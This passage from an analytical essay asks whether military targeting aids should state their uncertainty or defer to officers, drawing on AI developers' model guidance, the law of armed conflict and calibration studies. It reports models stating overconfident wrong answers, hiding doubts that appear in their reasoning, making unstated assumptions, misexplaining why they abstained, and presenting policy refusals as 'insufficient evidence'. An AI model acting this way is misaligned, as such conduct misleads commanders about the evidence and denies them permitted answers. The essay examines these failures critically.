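Software also can't list an alternative that it never formed. In a training exercise that Talbert took part in, a model monitoring a hotel's cameras lost track of a role-player who left by a side exit with head lowered and a simple disguise. The system moved that camera's feed down its ranking. An analyst found the person only by rewinding the footage and noticing an uneven walk. Even if the model had reported its confidence in every match it made, none of those figures would have pointed to the person it missed. This is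 one anecdote, and Talbert notes that the press accounts he also uses, about Israel's Lavender system, are politically contested. But the argument hardly depends on this evidence, since a commander can't choose an option that nobody has shown.

Talbert also proposes that the system show its recommendation first and reveal its confidence score only after the analyst has recorded a judgement, because the score pulls the analyst's own estimate towards it. This fits poorly with his other proposals, because a recommendation without its score is a bare best guess, which also influences the analyst. It would be more consistent to show the old image and its date first, then the recommendation and the score together. In two minutes, an officer could do this for one building but not for forty.

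Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a monograph from the US Army War College, extends the concern to the design of whole command systems. He argues that with AI, staffs spend less time assembling information and more time interpreting it, judging uncertainty and deciding what to do, so designers should ask whether a system supports that work. He proposes assessing the system's representational, inferential and adaptive fit. For the barracks, this would mean asking whether the system's picture matches what now stands on the site, whether the conclusion follows from the picture, and whether both change when the site does. The officer's aid may well fail the first test, and a reply that gives the age of the image lets the officer suspect that failure.

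Past performance has to stay among the standards for trusting a decision aid, because comparing its earlier answers with the facts is the only way to find out whether the answers it gives at 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. A good record in one war may still not carry over to the next, and Pfaff considers reliability, transparency and past performance insufficient as standards of trust for such systems.

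### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision on 29 October 2026 that arranges the guidance around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in practice. He quotes new wording that says the model may raise consequences a person has overlooked, but must not treat its prediction of what the person would eventually decide as a decision already made. An aid that followed this would mention the age of the image and leave the decision to strike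 to the officer.

The version OpenAI (2025) published a year earlier gives more detail on uncertainty. It calls for expressing doubt more explicitly when the stakes are high and lists outdated information as one cause of uncertainty. It also ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

How the model should answer at 70% depends on the gaps between the results as well as their ranking. If the results score 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 from best to worst, a confident answer averages 2.8, a hedged one 2.4 and no answer 2, so the model should answer confidently about the barracks. But if a confident wrong answer scores −4, which is more realistic when the error means bombing a school, the confident answer's average drops to 1.6 and the hedged one is best. With these revised scores, hedging is best whenever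 the chance of being right is between 50% and about 83%.

In the 2025 version, the model expresses doubt in ordinary words by default and avoids percentages unless a user or developer asks for them, so the developer of a military aid would have to request them. The passage on uncertainty is only a guideline that instructions can override, so a headquarters that wanted a plain yes or no could probably get one.

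OpenAI's examples include a case much like the officer's. A user sends a blurred photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. OpenAI counts it as a violation to reply that it looks like ibuprofen, or to give a flat "I can't answer that". In the approved reply, the assistant explains that the label is hard to make out and asks for the medicine's name. This deferral suggests that even a developer who ranks a hedged right answer above silence makes an exception when a wrong guess could poison somebody and the missing fact takes seconds to obtain.

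Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. It covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company says some of its specialised models don't fully fit it, so an armed force can't assume the model inside its targeting software follows the published text. Both companies also admit their models' behaviour can fall short of these documents.

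### A reply that takes ten seconds to read

A reply to the officer's question might look like this, with invented figures:

> Probably military (70%). Newest image: three years old. Main alternative: now in civilian use (25%). Fastest useful check: drone pass, 40 minutes.

These 22 words take about six seconds to read at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute, which leaves four seconds to take in the numbers.

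The judgement comes first, as Directive 203 requires, so an officer interrupted after two words still has the most likely answer. The probability comes next because those two words alone are only a best guess.

The age of the newest image is this estimate's weakest point. Stating it serves the same purpose as a confidence level but is shorter and harder to misunderstand, since an officer who reads only "low confidence" doesn't know what is wrong with the evidence. For another target, the line might read "one informant, untested" or "image partly under cloud".

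The main alternative matters because the ways of being wrong differ in cost. Suppose that no check is possible. On the scale used for the captain, hitting civilians costs 4 and sparing a military site costs 1. Let a bomb wasted on an empty building cost 0.1. In the sample reply, the building has a 25% chance of being in civilian use, and the remaining 5% can stand for an empty one. Striking then has an expected loss of about 1.0, against 0.7 for holding back. If the two figures were reversed, with 5% for civilian use and 25% for an empty building, striking would have an expected loss of about 0.23, still against 0.7. The building is 70% military both times, and yet the better choice changes. (The legal duty to verify the target applies in both cases.)

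The aid should include a check in its reply only if the result could change the decision. Naming the fastest such check gives the officer a specific request to take to whoever set the deadline. To do this, the aid needs data on which aircraft and sensors are free, and Maven already holds much of it.

If a ship has 44 seconds before impact, a reply that takes ten seconds to read would use almost a quarter of that time. In that case the reply should be just "hostile, 95%", or an alert that goes off at a threshold the captain set beforehand.

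### Vague words, stale caveats and false precision

Readers don't agree on what probability words mean. In a survey of 240 American intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers, most gave similar values for "likely" and "probable", but they did not agree satisfactorily on "possible". Official usage also varies between allies. The Canadian forecasts that Policy Options quotes use "almost certain" for 9 in 10, while Directive 203 reserves it for 95% and above. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* discusses a 2018 study in which readers estimated the probabilities that intelligence reports implied. Their estimates correlated strongly with their own forecasts. They may have read their own opinions into the text, though the correlation could also mean that the reports persuaded them.

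A fixed scale removes some of this confusion, but its steps are too wide for targeting. "Very likely" covers 80% to 95%, so a captain whose threshold for firing is 93% can't tell from the phrase whether it has been met. This is a good reason to print the number beside the word.

Another complaint is that people stop reading caveats that appear every time. Experiments would have to show how officers respond to warnings under pressure, but at ten seconds each, the replies for 1,000 targets would take one person nearly three hours to read. The aid can at least keep its caveats short and vary them with the evidence. OpenAI's 2025 guidance suggests mentioning uncertainty when it would or should influence what the user does. A building rated 98% on this morning's image needs one line, while the barracks needs all four. If hundreds of replies a day include the words "three years old", the problem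 is in the target database, and deleting the warning would hide it.

An aid can meet the remaining objection, that "70%" looks more exact than the evidence allows, by rounding its figures. Rounding reduces accuracy very little. By the formula for the Brier score, rounding to the nearest ten per cent adds at most 0.0025 to the aid's average score, while replacing 70% with a flat "yes" adds 0.09, or 36 times as much.

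An unsupported figure is a more serious problem than an overly precise one. A language model can write "70%" whether or not the evidence supports it. If nobody has compared the aid's earlier percentages with what later checks found, the officer has no reason to believe this one, and leaving it out would be more honest. The reply would then give the officer an opinion, an old image, a plausible alternative and a check that takes 40 minutes, which is nearly a deferral.

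## The case for handing the question back

A deferral leaves out the opinion too. The case for deferring whenever the evidence falls below some standard rests partly on the law of armed conflict and partly on a worry that a machine's answer displaces the judgement this law expects from a commander.

### What attackers must verify

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 57, people who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't one. Under Article 52, whether a building is a military objective depends on "the circumstances ruling at the time", but the officer's image of the barracks is three years old.

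The treaty also has rules for cases of doubt. Under Article 50, attackers who doubt whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Under Article 52, if they doubt whether a house, a school or another place normally dedicated to civilian purposes is in military use, they must presume that it is not. This protects the officer's building less than one might expect, because a barracks is not normally dedicated to civilian purposes, so an old photograph alone doesn't trigger the presumption. A sign that the building has become a school would, but planners will find such a sign only if they look, so the duty to verify matters more for the barracks than the presumption does.

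Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, reads Article 57 strictly. He was a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) but wrote in his own name. He argues that attackers who are in doubt must get more information before they launch the attack, and that a bombing raid based on mere suspicion is unlawful. He says they must also update what they know if time has passed between the plan and the attack. He requires attackers to systematically use the most effective means reasonably available to them, but doesn't require certainty or expect every state to own the best sensors.

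By 2023, 174 states had joined the protocol, according to the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a commentary from the law-of-war centre at the US military academy. The United States and Israel have not joined. Quéguiner argues that the protocol's duty to verify only restated existing law, in which case it binds them anyway. The rules on doubt are more disputed. The 2015 first edition of the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* said that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status, partly because such a presumption might encourage defenders to mix soldiers with civilians.

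The Pentagon reversed this in July 2023. *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024) explains that commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Commanders need an "honest and genuine belief" that the target is military, and speculation is not enough. But the manual sets no fixed standard of proof, and it lets commanders attack "even if they have some doubt", provided they act in good faith and take feasible precautions. Britain reads the treaty similarly and applies its presumptions only when the doubt is substantial.

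The law therefore sets no percentage below which an aid should stop giving judgements. It also treats belief and verification as separate requirements. An officer who is honestly 70%, or even 95%, confident that the building is military must still carry out any check that is feasible. The expected-loss calculation for the barracks allowed a strike without a check if confidence was above 98.75%, but a court might not accept that figure as an excuse for skipping the check if a drone was available to make one.

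All of these duties fall on people, so software can't break Article 57, and nothing in the article requires an aid to stay silent. The legal argument for deferral is indirect. If the aid answers "military" after only looking up an old entry, an officer in a hurry may assume it has run a check.

The Lieber Institute's commentary argues that if planners know a bias leads to misidentified targets, and know that a measure such as training reduces it, the law requires that measure as a feasible precaution. The manual, by contrast, treats such measures as going beyond what the law requires. The commentary's reasoning would also apply to an aid's settings. If trials showed that officers hit fewer wrong targets when the aid deferred, an armed force would find it hard to argue that the law made that setting optional.

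### How much time "feasible" allows

The American manual defines feasible precautions as those that are practicable in all the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. Its examples include reviewing how reliable the information is, checking the location against no-strike lists, rechecking approved targets at reasonable intervals and gathering more information with reconnaissance aircraft. For ships and aircraft, the examples include ordering a vessel to stop or giving directions from an intercepting aircraft, and watching the response.

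Less is feasible when there is less time. A ship's crew with 44 seconds can do little more than read the radar track and try the radio. A force that has found a launcher about to move has longer. Quéguiner accepts that such emerging targets need a faster analysis, based on criteria fixed in advance, but insists that it must still allow for precautions. He cites reports from Iraq in 2003 that the American method of estimating civilian harm usually worked rather well for planned targets, but that there was no time for a precise enough assessment of emerging ones.

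A drone could look at the barracks within 40 minutes. Whether that check is feasible depends on whether an imposed deadline counts as a shortage of time, and the manual can support either answer. It says that the law does not stop commanders from acting "at the speed of relevance", and a commander could argue that the pace of the campaign is itself a military consideration. But it also refers to the time "reasonably available". If a superior can grant another hour without serious loss, that hour is reasonably available, even if there is a quota for the first day. The second reading is stronger, because the first would let an armed force reduce its own legal duties by setting itself tighter deadlines.

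### Human judgement at machine speed

*Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) examines how decision aids affect a commander's thinking about proportionality, the rule that expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Dorsey, a lawyer at Utrecht University, starts from the standard of the reasonable military commander, under which a decision is judged against what a trained and competent commander would have decided in good faith under the same conditions. Applying the rule takes judgement about a particular situation, and Dorsey fears that aids turn that judgement into arithmetic.

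She describes two ways this could happen. One is anchoring. If the aid gives an early estimate of civilian deaths, the commander may keep later judgements close to it, even after new information suggests a different number. The other is volume. An aid can produce so many targets that staff under time pressure skip verification. Some armed forces had already moved towards numerical thresholds before AI arrived, by setting a "non-combatant casualty cutoff value", a number of expected civilian deaths below which a strike may need no higher approval.

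"Military, 70%" is also an anchor for the officer. Someone who saw only the old image and its date might have said 50%, or declined to guess. Dorsey doesn't ask for aids that withhold answers, and her recommendations centre on training and safeguards for human reasoning. She also overstates when she writes that such systems can't handle uncertainty, since an aid that answers "70%" is expressing it. Her argument is strongest when the figure is untested, because it then sways the commander without providing any information.

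*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) comes closer to a case for deferral. It distinguishes inherent from induced scarcity of time, which corresponds to genuine versus imposed deadlines.

Amoroso and colleagues' example of inherent scarcity is nuclear early warning, where a missile usually takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact. Supporters of AI hope that faster detection will give leaders more time to think. Amoroso and colleagues reply that even a system with excellent average accuracy can raise a rare false alarm. Because a false alarm could lead to an unjustified nuclear strike, people must check every alarm, and the checking may use up the time saved. If an aid detects a launch five minutes sooner but its alarm takes six minutes to check, leaders have one minute less to think.

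Their example of induced scarcity is Israel's reported use of AI in Gaza. The details are allegations by anonymous sources who spoke to +972 Magazine. One source described a rise from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. Others described pressure to approve more targets. They said each person marked by the Lavender system got about 20 seconds of review, a sixth of the officer's two minutes, mainly to confirm that the target was male.

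Amoroso and colleagues conclude that a person who formally approves each strike may still not control it. They want that person to be a fail-safe who can catch errors a machine would make but a human wouldn't. This requires time, understandable output and superiors who don't punish dissent. They therefore recommend that designers build systems that slow people down when they make high-stakes judgements. A deferral slows the decision because somebody must find the missing evidence or decide to go on without it before the process can continue.

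The ICRC holds similar but less far-reaching positions. Dorsey cites a 2024 post on its blog which says that decision aids can inform decisions about lawful targets but should never replace human judgement. She also quotes its warning that algorithms trained on overly permissive rules would bring death and destruction "at greater speed and on a larger scale". Amoroso and colleagues note that the ICRC has asked for limits on the duration, scope and scale of autonomous weapons' use, so that people can supervise them and intervene in time.

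Some evidence suggests that officers do not automatically approve what a decision aid recommends. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes an experiment he ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision aid, but this difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. The researchers found no automation bias. This is one study, and Shereshevsky urges caution, but it weakens any case for handing the question back that simply assumes officers will follow the aid.

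Shereshevsky also points out that the law of armed conflict permits attacks on military objectives and never requires them. A commander who waits for the missing image may lose time or an opportunity, but does not break any targeting rule.

### Deferral is not policy refusal

New evidence can resolve a deferral but not a refusal based on a rule, so an officer can tell them apart by asking the aid what fact would change its reply. If the aid can't name one, it is probably applying a rule, even if it calls its reply a deferral.

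Confusing deferrals with policy refusals causes practical harm. Suppose a developer has trained a model to avoid targeting questions, and the model writes "insufficient evidence" because that sounds more polite. The officer sends a drone to gather more evidence, waits 40 minutes and gets the same reply. The officer then has good reason to ignore the aid's genuine deferrals too. If a buyer instead counts every missing answer as a refusal and trains the model to refuse less, the training would remove deferrals as well as policy refusals, and the model would guess about the barracks.

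The best-known dispute over a military AI model's limits concerned policy. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the appeals court's opinion, reports that Anthropic later loosened its terms for national security work but kept contractual bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and the company refused on the 26th. The government then labelled it a supply-chain risk and banned its products from Pentagon systems.

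The government used two statutes, so two courts heard the case, and they disagreed. In the California suit, Anthropic claimed that the government was shutting it out for disagreeing with the administration, as Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The federal district court there set aside one designation on 27 August. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) says of the government's written justification that the "record is slim". On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1, finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in Claude.

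Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November, Morse thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

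The two sides also disagree about how much control a supplier may keep over the use of its system. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank, objects to the California ruling. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that armed forces face operational uncertainty when the maker of a critical system keeps control over lawful uses. On a related point, Anthropic's lawyers told the appeals court in May that the government can simply not buy a model that doesn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

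Both arguments have merit, and they are compatible. A supplier may refuse to sell for certain uses and a buyer may go elsewhere, but the buyer needs to know before a war which questions the product will not answer. Neither of Anthropic's two bans concerned the quality of evidence. If an aid answers that a three-year-old image can't establish what a building is today, that is a claim about the evidence, and the officer can test it by getting a new image.

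The dispute still matters for deferral, because somebody has to choose the standard of evidence. If the supplier hides that standard inside the model and can change it with an update, Thayer's worry about outside control applies to deferral too. The armed force should therefore set the standard itself, in writing, for each kind of target and deadline. The supplier should build a model that can apply the standard, and should report how accurately the model does so.

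### From a warning label to a locked list

Deferral can take milder or stricter forms. For the barracks, four of them would work like this:

| Form | What the officer gets | What has to happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Answer marked as unverified | "Military, according to the database. Not verified for three years." | Nothing, but the mark stays on the entry |
| Evidence without a recommendation | The image, its date and the database entry | The officer forms a judgement |
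| Referral to a named analyst | The analyst's name and the missing check | The analyst answers or orders the check |
| Block on the strike list | A notice that the entry can't go forward | Somebody verifies the target or overrides the block |

The mildest form hardly counts as deferral, since the officer still gets an answer. But a weaponeer or lawyer who later receives the entry would see from the mark that nobody has checked it. They might not learn this if it appeared only in a chat window. The software could also restore the mark once a check reaches a certain age, in line with the manual's advice to review approved targets at reasonable intervals.

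Showing the evidence without a recommendation removes the anchoring that worries Dorsey. This works well when the answer depends on one image and the officer knows how to read it. But an officer with 30 ambiguous intercepts and two minutes to read them would probably skim them and guess.

Referral to an analyst fits a proposal by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, who want the Pentagon to name one accountable person in the chain of command for every engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. But referral requires enough people to check the deferred targets. Suppose an aid handles 1,000 targets in a day and defers on a tenth of them, and each deferral takes an analyst half an hour. The checking would take 50 hours, or two and a half hours for each member of a 20-person targeting cell. If the aid deferred on half the targets, each member would have twelve and a half hours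 of checking, which probably wouldn't fit in a shift.

Recent American cuts make such staffing less likely. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) describes an unreleased Pentagon report on the department's centre for protecting civilians. The centre lost most of its staff and scrapped a database of records while developing an AI assistant to speed up its work. *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that the resulting criticism may lead to a partial restoration. The staff who left would not necessarily have answered questions about a barracks, but handing a question back is of little use if no one is there to answer it.

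A block on the strike list is the strictest form and gives the strongest protection against haste. Without an override, it would also take the decision away from the commander, and the software would no longer be a decision aid. A workable version would let a commander of a certain rank release the target after recording a name and a reason. Recording a reason takes about a minute, which is a small burden for a planned strike on a building but far too long when a missile is 44 seconds away, so air defence needs an exemption.

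### Worse guesses, looser tools and shifted blame

The most serious objection, raised earlier, is that an officer left without an answer may guess worse than the aid. Suppose the aid is right about 70% of buildings like the barracks, an unaided officer is right about 60%, and, for simplicity, a check always gives the right answer. If officers act on the aid's best guess, they are wrong 30% of the time. If the aid defers, some officers order a check, and the rest guess and are wrong 40% of the time. Deferral therefore produces fewer errors than the aid's best guess if more than a quarter of the officers order a check.

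Deferral is less likely to improve on a reply that states its uncertainty, such as "70%, image three years old", because that reply also leads some officers to check. If half of them do, only 15% of all decisions are wrong, and deferral does better only if it leads more than 62.5% of officers to check. Which reply is better therefore depends on how officers behave. When no check can finish in time, deferral has no benefit, and the aid should give whatever judgement it has, with its uncertainty.

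Officers may also turn to a less careful tool. The Pentagon's move to replace Claude shows that a buyer who dislikes a supplier's limits can look for another supplier, and an officer with a second chatbot can do the same in seconds. Training a single model to defer can't prevent this, but a control on the strike list can, because it blocks unverified entries whichever program or person proposed them. However, the armed force has to want that control, and a command that grades its staff on speed may switch it off.

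The law gives little support for the idea that deferral shifts responsibility from the commander to the supplier, since Article 57 places the duty on those who plan or decide on the attack. Quéguiner adds that intelligence services answer for unreliable information and that commanders answer for negligent decisions based on good information. A best guess may make responsibility less clear than a deferral does, because a deferral leaves the officer no machine judgement to blame. Amoroso and colleagues point out that an operator who overrides a machine takes the blame if the override goes wrong, while one who follows it can blame the machine.

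The enemy could also exploit deferral. Yugoslavia used decoys against NATO's bombers in 1999, and an opponent who knew that an aid deferred on ambiguous buildings could make many buildings ambiguous. This is the Pentagon's old objection to presuming civilian status, and it is still partly valid. A commander can reduce this risk by treating the deferral as a request for a check. If the feasible checks leave some doubt, the American manual still allows an attack in good faith. An aid that kept deferring after those checks would apply a stricter standard than the law does.

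## Whether models know when they are likely to be wrong

To defer at the right moments, state its uncertainty, or answer "hostile" only above a set threshold, an aid needs some signal of when its answer is likely to be wrong. Language models have such a signal, and it usually separates more reliable answers from less reliable ones better than chance. But the percentages they state are often too high, and none of those percentages allows for an out-of-date record unless the aid takes the record's age into account.

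### Measuring calibration on ten answers

Suppose an aid identifies what ten buildings are used for, and a ground team later visits all ten. The aid stated 90% confidence in five of its answers and 60% in the other five. A reliability table compares each stated confidence level with the share of those answers that were correct.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
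| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 10 points |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 20 points |

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each row. If a row holds *n* of the *N* answers, with a mean stated confidence of *c* and a share *a* of right answers, then

ECE = the sum over all rows of (*n*/*N*) × |*c* − *a*|

For the ten buildings this is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15.

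The Brier score, familiar from the Canadian forecasts, is calculated from individual answers instead of rows. It is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The four right answers at 90% contribute 0.01 each and the wrong one 0.81. The two right answers at 60% contribute 0.16 each and the three wrong ones 0.36 each. The total for the ten answers is 2.25, so the score is 0.225.

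Suppose a second aid states 60% for every building and also gets six of the ten right. Its ECE is zero, but its Brier score is 0.24, slightly worse than the first aid's, because it has no discrimination. A third measure, AUROC, measures only discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The first aid scores 0.71, and the second scores 0.5, which is no better than chance.

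Good ranking is useful because an armed force with enough checked answers can correct the figures afterwards. If it relabelled the first aid's 90% as 80% and its 60% as 40%, the Brier score would fall to 0.20 without any change to the model. No relabelling can improve the second aid. Ten answers are far too few to base such a correction on, because even an aid that was right on exactly 90% of the answers it marked 90% would get at least one of five such answers wrong about 41% of the time.

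### Where a signal of doubt can come from

A language model writes text in pieces called tokens and computes a probability for each possible next token. These probabilities provide one of four common measures of the model's confidence.

| Signal | How to get it for the barracks | Practical limit |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Ask "Is it military?" and read the probability of the token "Yes" | Suppliers of commercial models often withhold it |
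| Spoken percentage | Ask the model to write a percentage beside its answer | Changes with the wording of the request |
| Agreement | Ask several times and count how many answers match | Multiplies the computing time |
| Internal probe | Train a small classifier to predict errors from the model's internal activity | Needs access to the model's internals and a stock of checked answers |

In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues showed that, with the right prompt, a model could estimate the probability that its answer was correct, and that these estimates were better calibrated in larger models. Later work has found such signals of correctness harder to measure than these early results suggested.

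*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) compared token probability with the percentage the model stated, using identical answers from five open models. Token probability had an average AUROC of 0.57 when measured after the bare question, below the stated percentage's 0.70, but 0.76 when measured after the prompt that had produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, this change clearly reversed which signal ranked the answers better. A supplier's statement that a model is "well calibrated" therefore means little unless the supplier tested it with the same prompt the headquarters will use.

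Kim and Kang also supplied answers and asked the models to rate them. The models gave correct answers and plausible wrong ones nearly the same ratings. An officer who asks "It's still a barracks, isn't it?" may therefore get a less informative figure than one who asks what the building is.

A probe of a model's internal states can detect uncertainty that the model's written answer doesn't show. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, often fail to decline unsolvable problems even when their internal states indicate that the problems are unsolvable. Such a probe would help an armed force that runs a model on its own computers. A force that only rents access has to rely on the confidence percentage the model states or on asking it the same question several times.

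### How often recent models are right

Some recent models state their confidence about as well as a person does. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 unpublished four-choice questions to 15 models and asked for a percentage with each answer. The baseline of guessing at random and stating 25% each time would give a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, and a volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than this baseline. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest models.

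A quarter of the questions had answers that a model could not work out, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The better models stated about 25% confidence on these and were right more often than that. This is encouraging for the barracks question, because somebody also has to go and look to find out what stands there today. But the barracks question comes with an old photograph that could suggest an answer, and the kiosk question does not.

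*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports a test closer to the work of an intelligence staff. Sánchez, who works for the company Toryx, gave six leading models 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each. In one condition the folder held only the files with the answer, and in the other it also held many irrelevant files. The table covers answers for which the models rated their confidence at 90% or higher.

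| Model | Folder | Answers | Mean stated confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Relevant files only | 97 | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | All files | 81 | 93.5% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.6-sol (OpenAI) | Relevant files only | 123 | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6-sol (OpenAI) | All files | 118 | 98.4% | 81.4% |

With the smaller folder, Fable 5's high confidence figures almost exactly matched how often its answers were correct. GPT-5.6-sol gave every answer a confidence above 90%, so its percentages hardly distinguished correct answers from wrong ones. A captain whose threshold for firing is 93% confidence would fire on an answer stated at 98%. If that answer's true chance of being correct were 82%, firing would have an expected loss of 0.72 on the earlier scale, compared with 0.25 for checking first.

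Across all six models, 72% of the wrong answers in the full folder came with a stated confidence of 80% or more. That share fell to about 50% when Sánchez provisionally regraded answers that the software had marked wrong, some only because of their format, so the gaps in the table are probably somewhat too wide. Under both gradings, the models tended to fail on the same questions. Asking a second company's model about the barracks is therefore not an independent check, and both models would also read the same database.

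Models do much worse at predicting whether they will solve a hard problem. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it rated itself at least 50% likely to resolve. For the 87 conjectures that remained after an audit, it had given itself an average 62% chance of success, but it resolved 10%. Its ratings still helped distinguish the conjectures it resolved from those it did not, with an AUROC of 0.71. It resolved nearly a quarter of the 17 it rated at 75% or higher, compared with 7% of the rest.

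Forecasting a proof differs from judging a photograph, and the way the model chose its problems probably widened the gap. Anyone who picks the cases they rate highest will pick many that they have rated too highly. Targeting software makes the same kind of selection when it ranks thousands of candidates and sends the top hundred to a commander. It can be overconfident about those hundred even if it is well calibrated over all its detections.

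Calibration can also change between versions of the same model. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested models on filling gaps in proofs and found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.27 for Gemini 3 and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1. GPT-5.2 also had an ECE of 0.12, and at its highest confidence level its error was under 0.01. Updating the model behind an aid can therefore invalidate the aid's old reliability table, whether calibration improves or worsens.

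### Questions the evidence cannot settle

Many models answer without giving a percentage or any other sign of doubt, even when a question lacks the information needed. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some rested on a false premise, some left out a necessary fact, and some concerned facts that might have changed since the model's training. For several sets of mathematics and science problems, the researchers deleted the background and kept only the final question. They measured how often each model held back when it should have, counting caveats and expressions of doubt as well as deferral. Another language model judged the replies and agreed with human judges on 88% of a sample.

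The 20 models, including GPT-4o and o1, dated from 2024 and early 2025. Their results ranged from near-perfect on one set of known unknowns to almost zero on a medical set. Size hardly mattered, as Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally often. The more accurate models tended to abstain less on questions whose answers had changed since training.

Training models to reason made them worse at declining to answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that abstention fell by 24% on average while accuracy rose. Letting the models reason for longer generally had the same two effects. The researchers suspect this is because training that rewards only correct answers will sometimes reward a guess but never an admission of ignorance. The written reasoning often contained doubts that the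 final answer left out, so an officer might read "Yes, it is a military site" without seeing that the aid's reasoning mentioned a three-year-old image.

A prompt that described when not to answer made both kinds of model abstain more often. Such a prompt is easy to add and worth using, although the researchers doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness.

Newer models still have the problem. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and two other models lists of people's preferences and asked questions that the lists could not settle. In several settings, the models recognised almost none of these questions as unanswerable. They usually made an assumption and seldom mentioned it. For example, when neither of two bundles of goods was clearly better, they nearly always chose the one with the single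 best item, even if the other held 20 items. The equivalent assumption about the barracks is that the building's use has not changed. An officer can't question that assumption if the reply leaves it out.

### Deferring on questions the model could answer

A prompt can also make a model hold back too often. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three small commercial models true-or-false logic problems that all had an answer. When given "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 points on average. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" had almost the same effect. The researchers warn that doubtful wording in a user's question might also do this, but they tested only the extra option.

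When Ling and colleagues removed the option to abstain and asked the skipped questions again, the models got about 66% right. A coin toss would get 50%, so this is weaker evidence that the models could answer than Ling and colleagues take it to be. If the models could answer some of the questions and guessed the rest, they could answer only about a third, so much of the abstaining may have been justified. But when asked why they had abstained, the models wrongly attributed it to the question in at least 94.6% of cases, although every question had an answer. An aid that defers on the barracks might likewise attribute this to the evidence when the difficulty lies in its own reasoning, and the officer would then send a drone unnecessarily.

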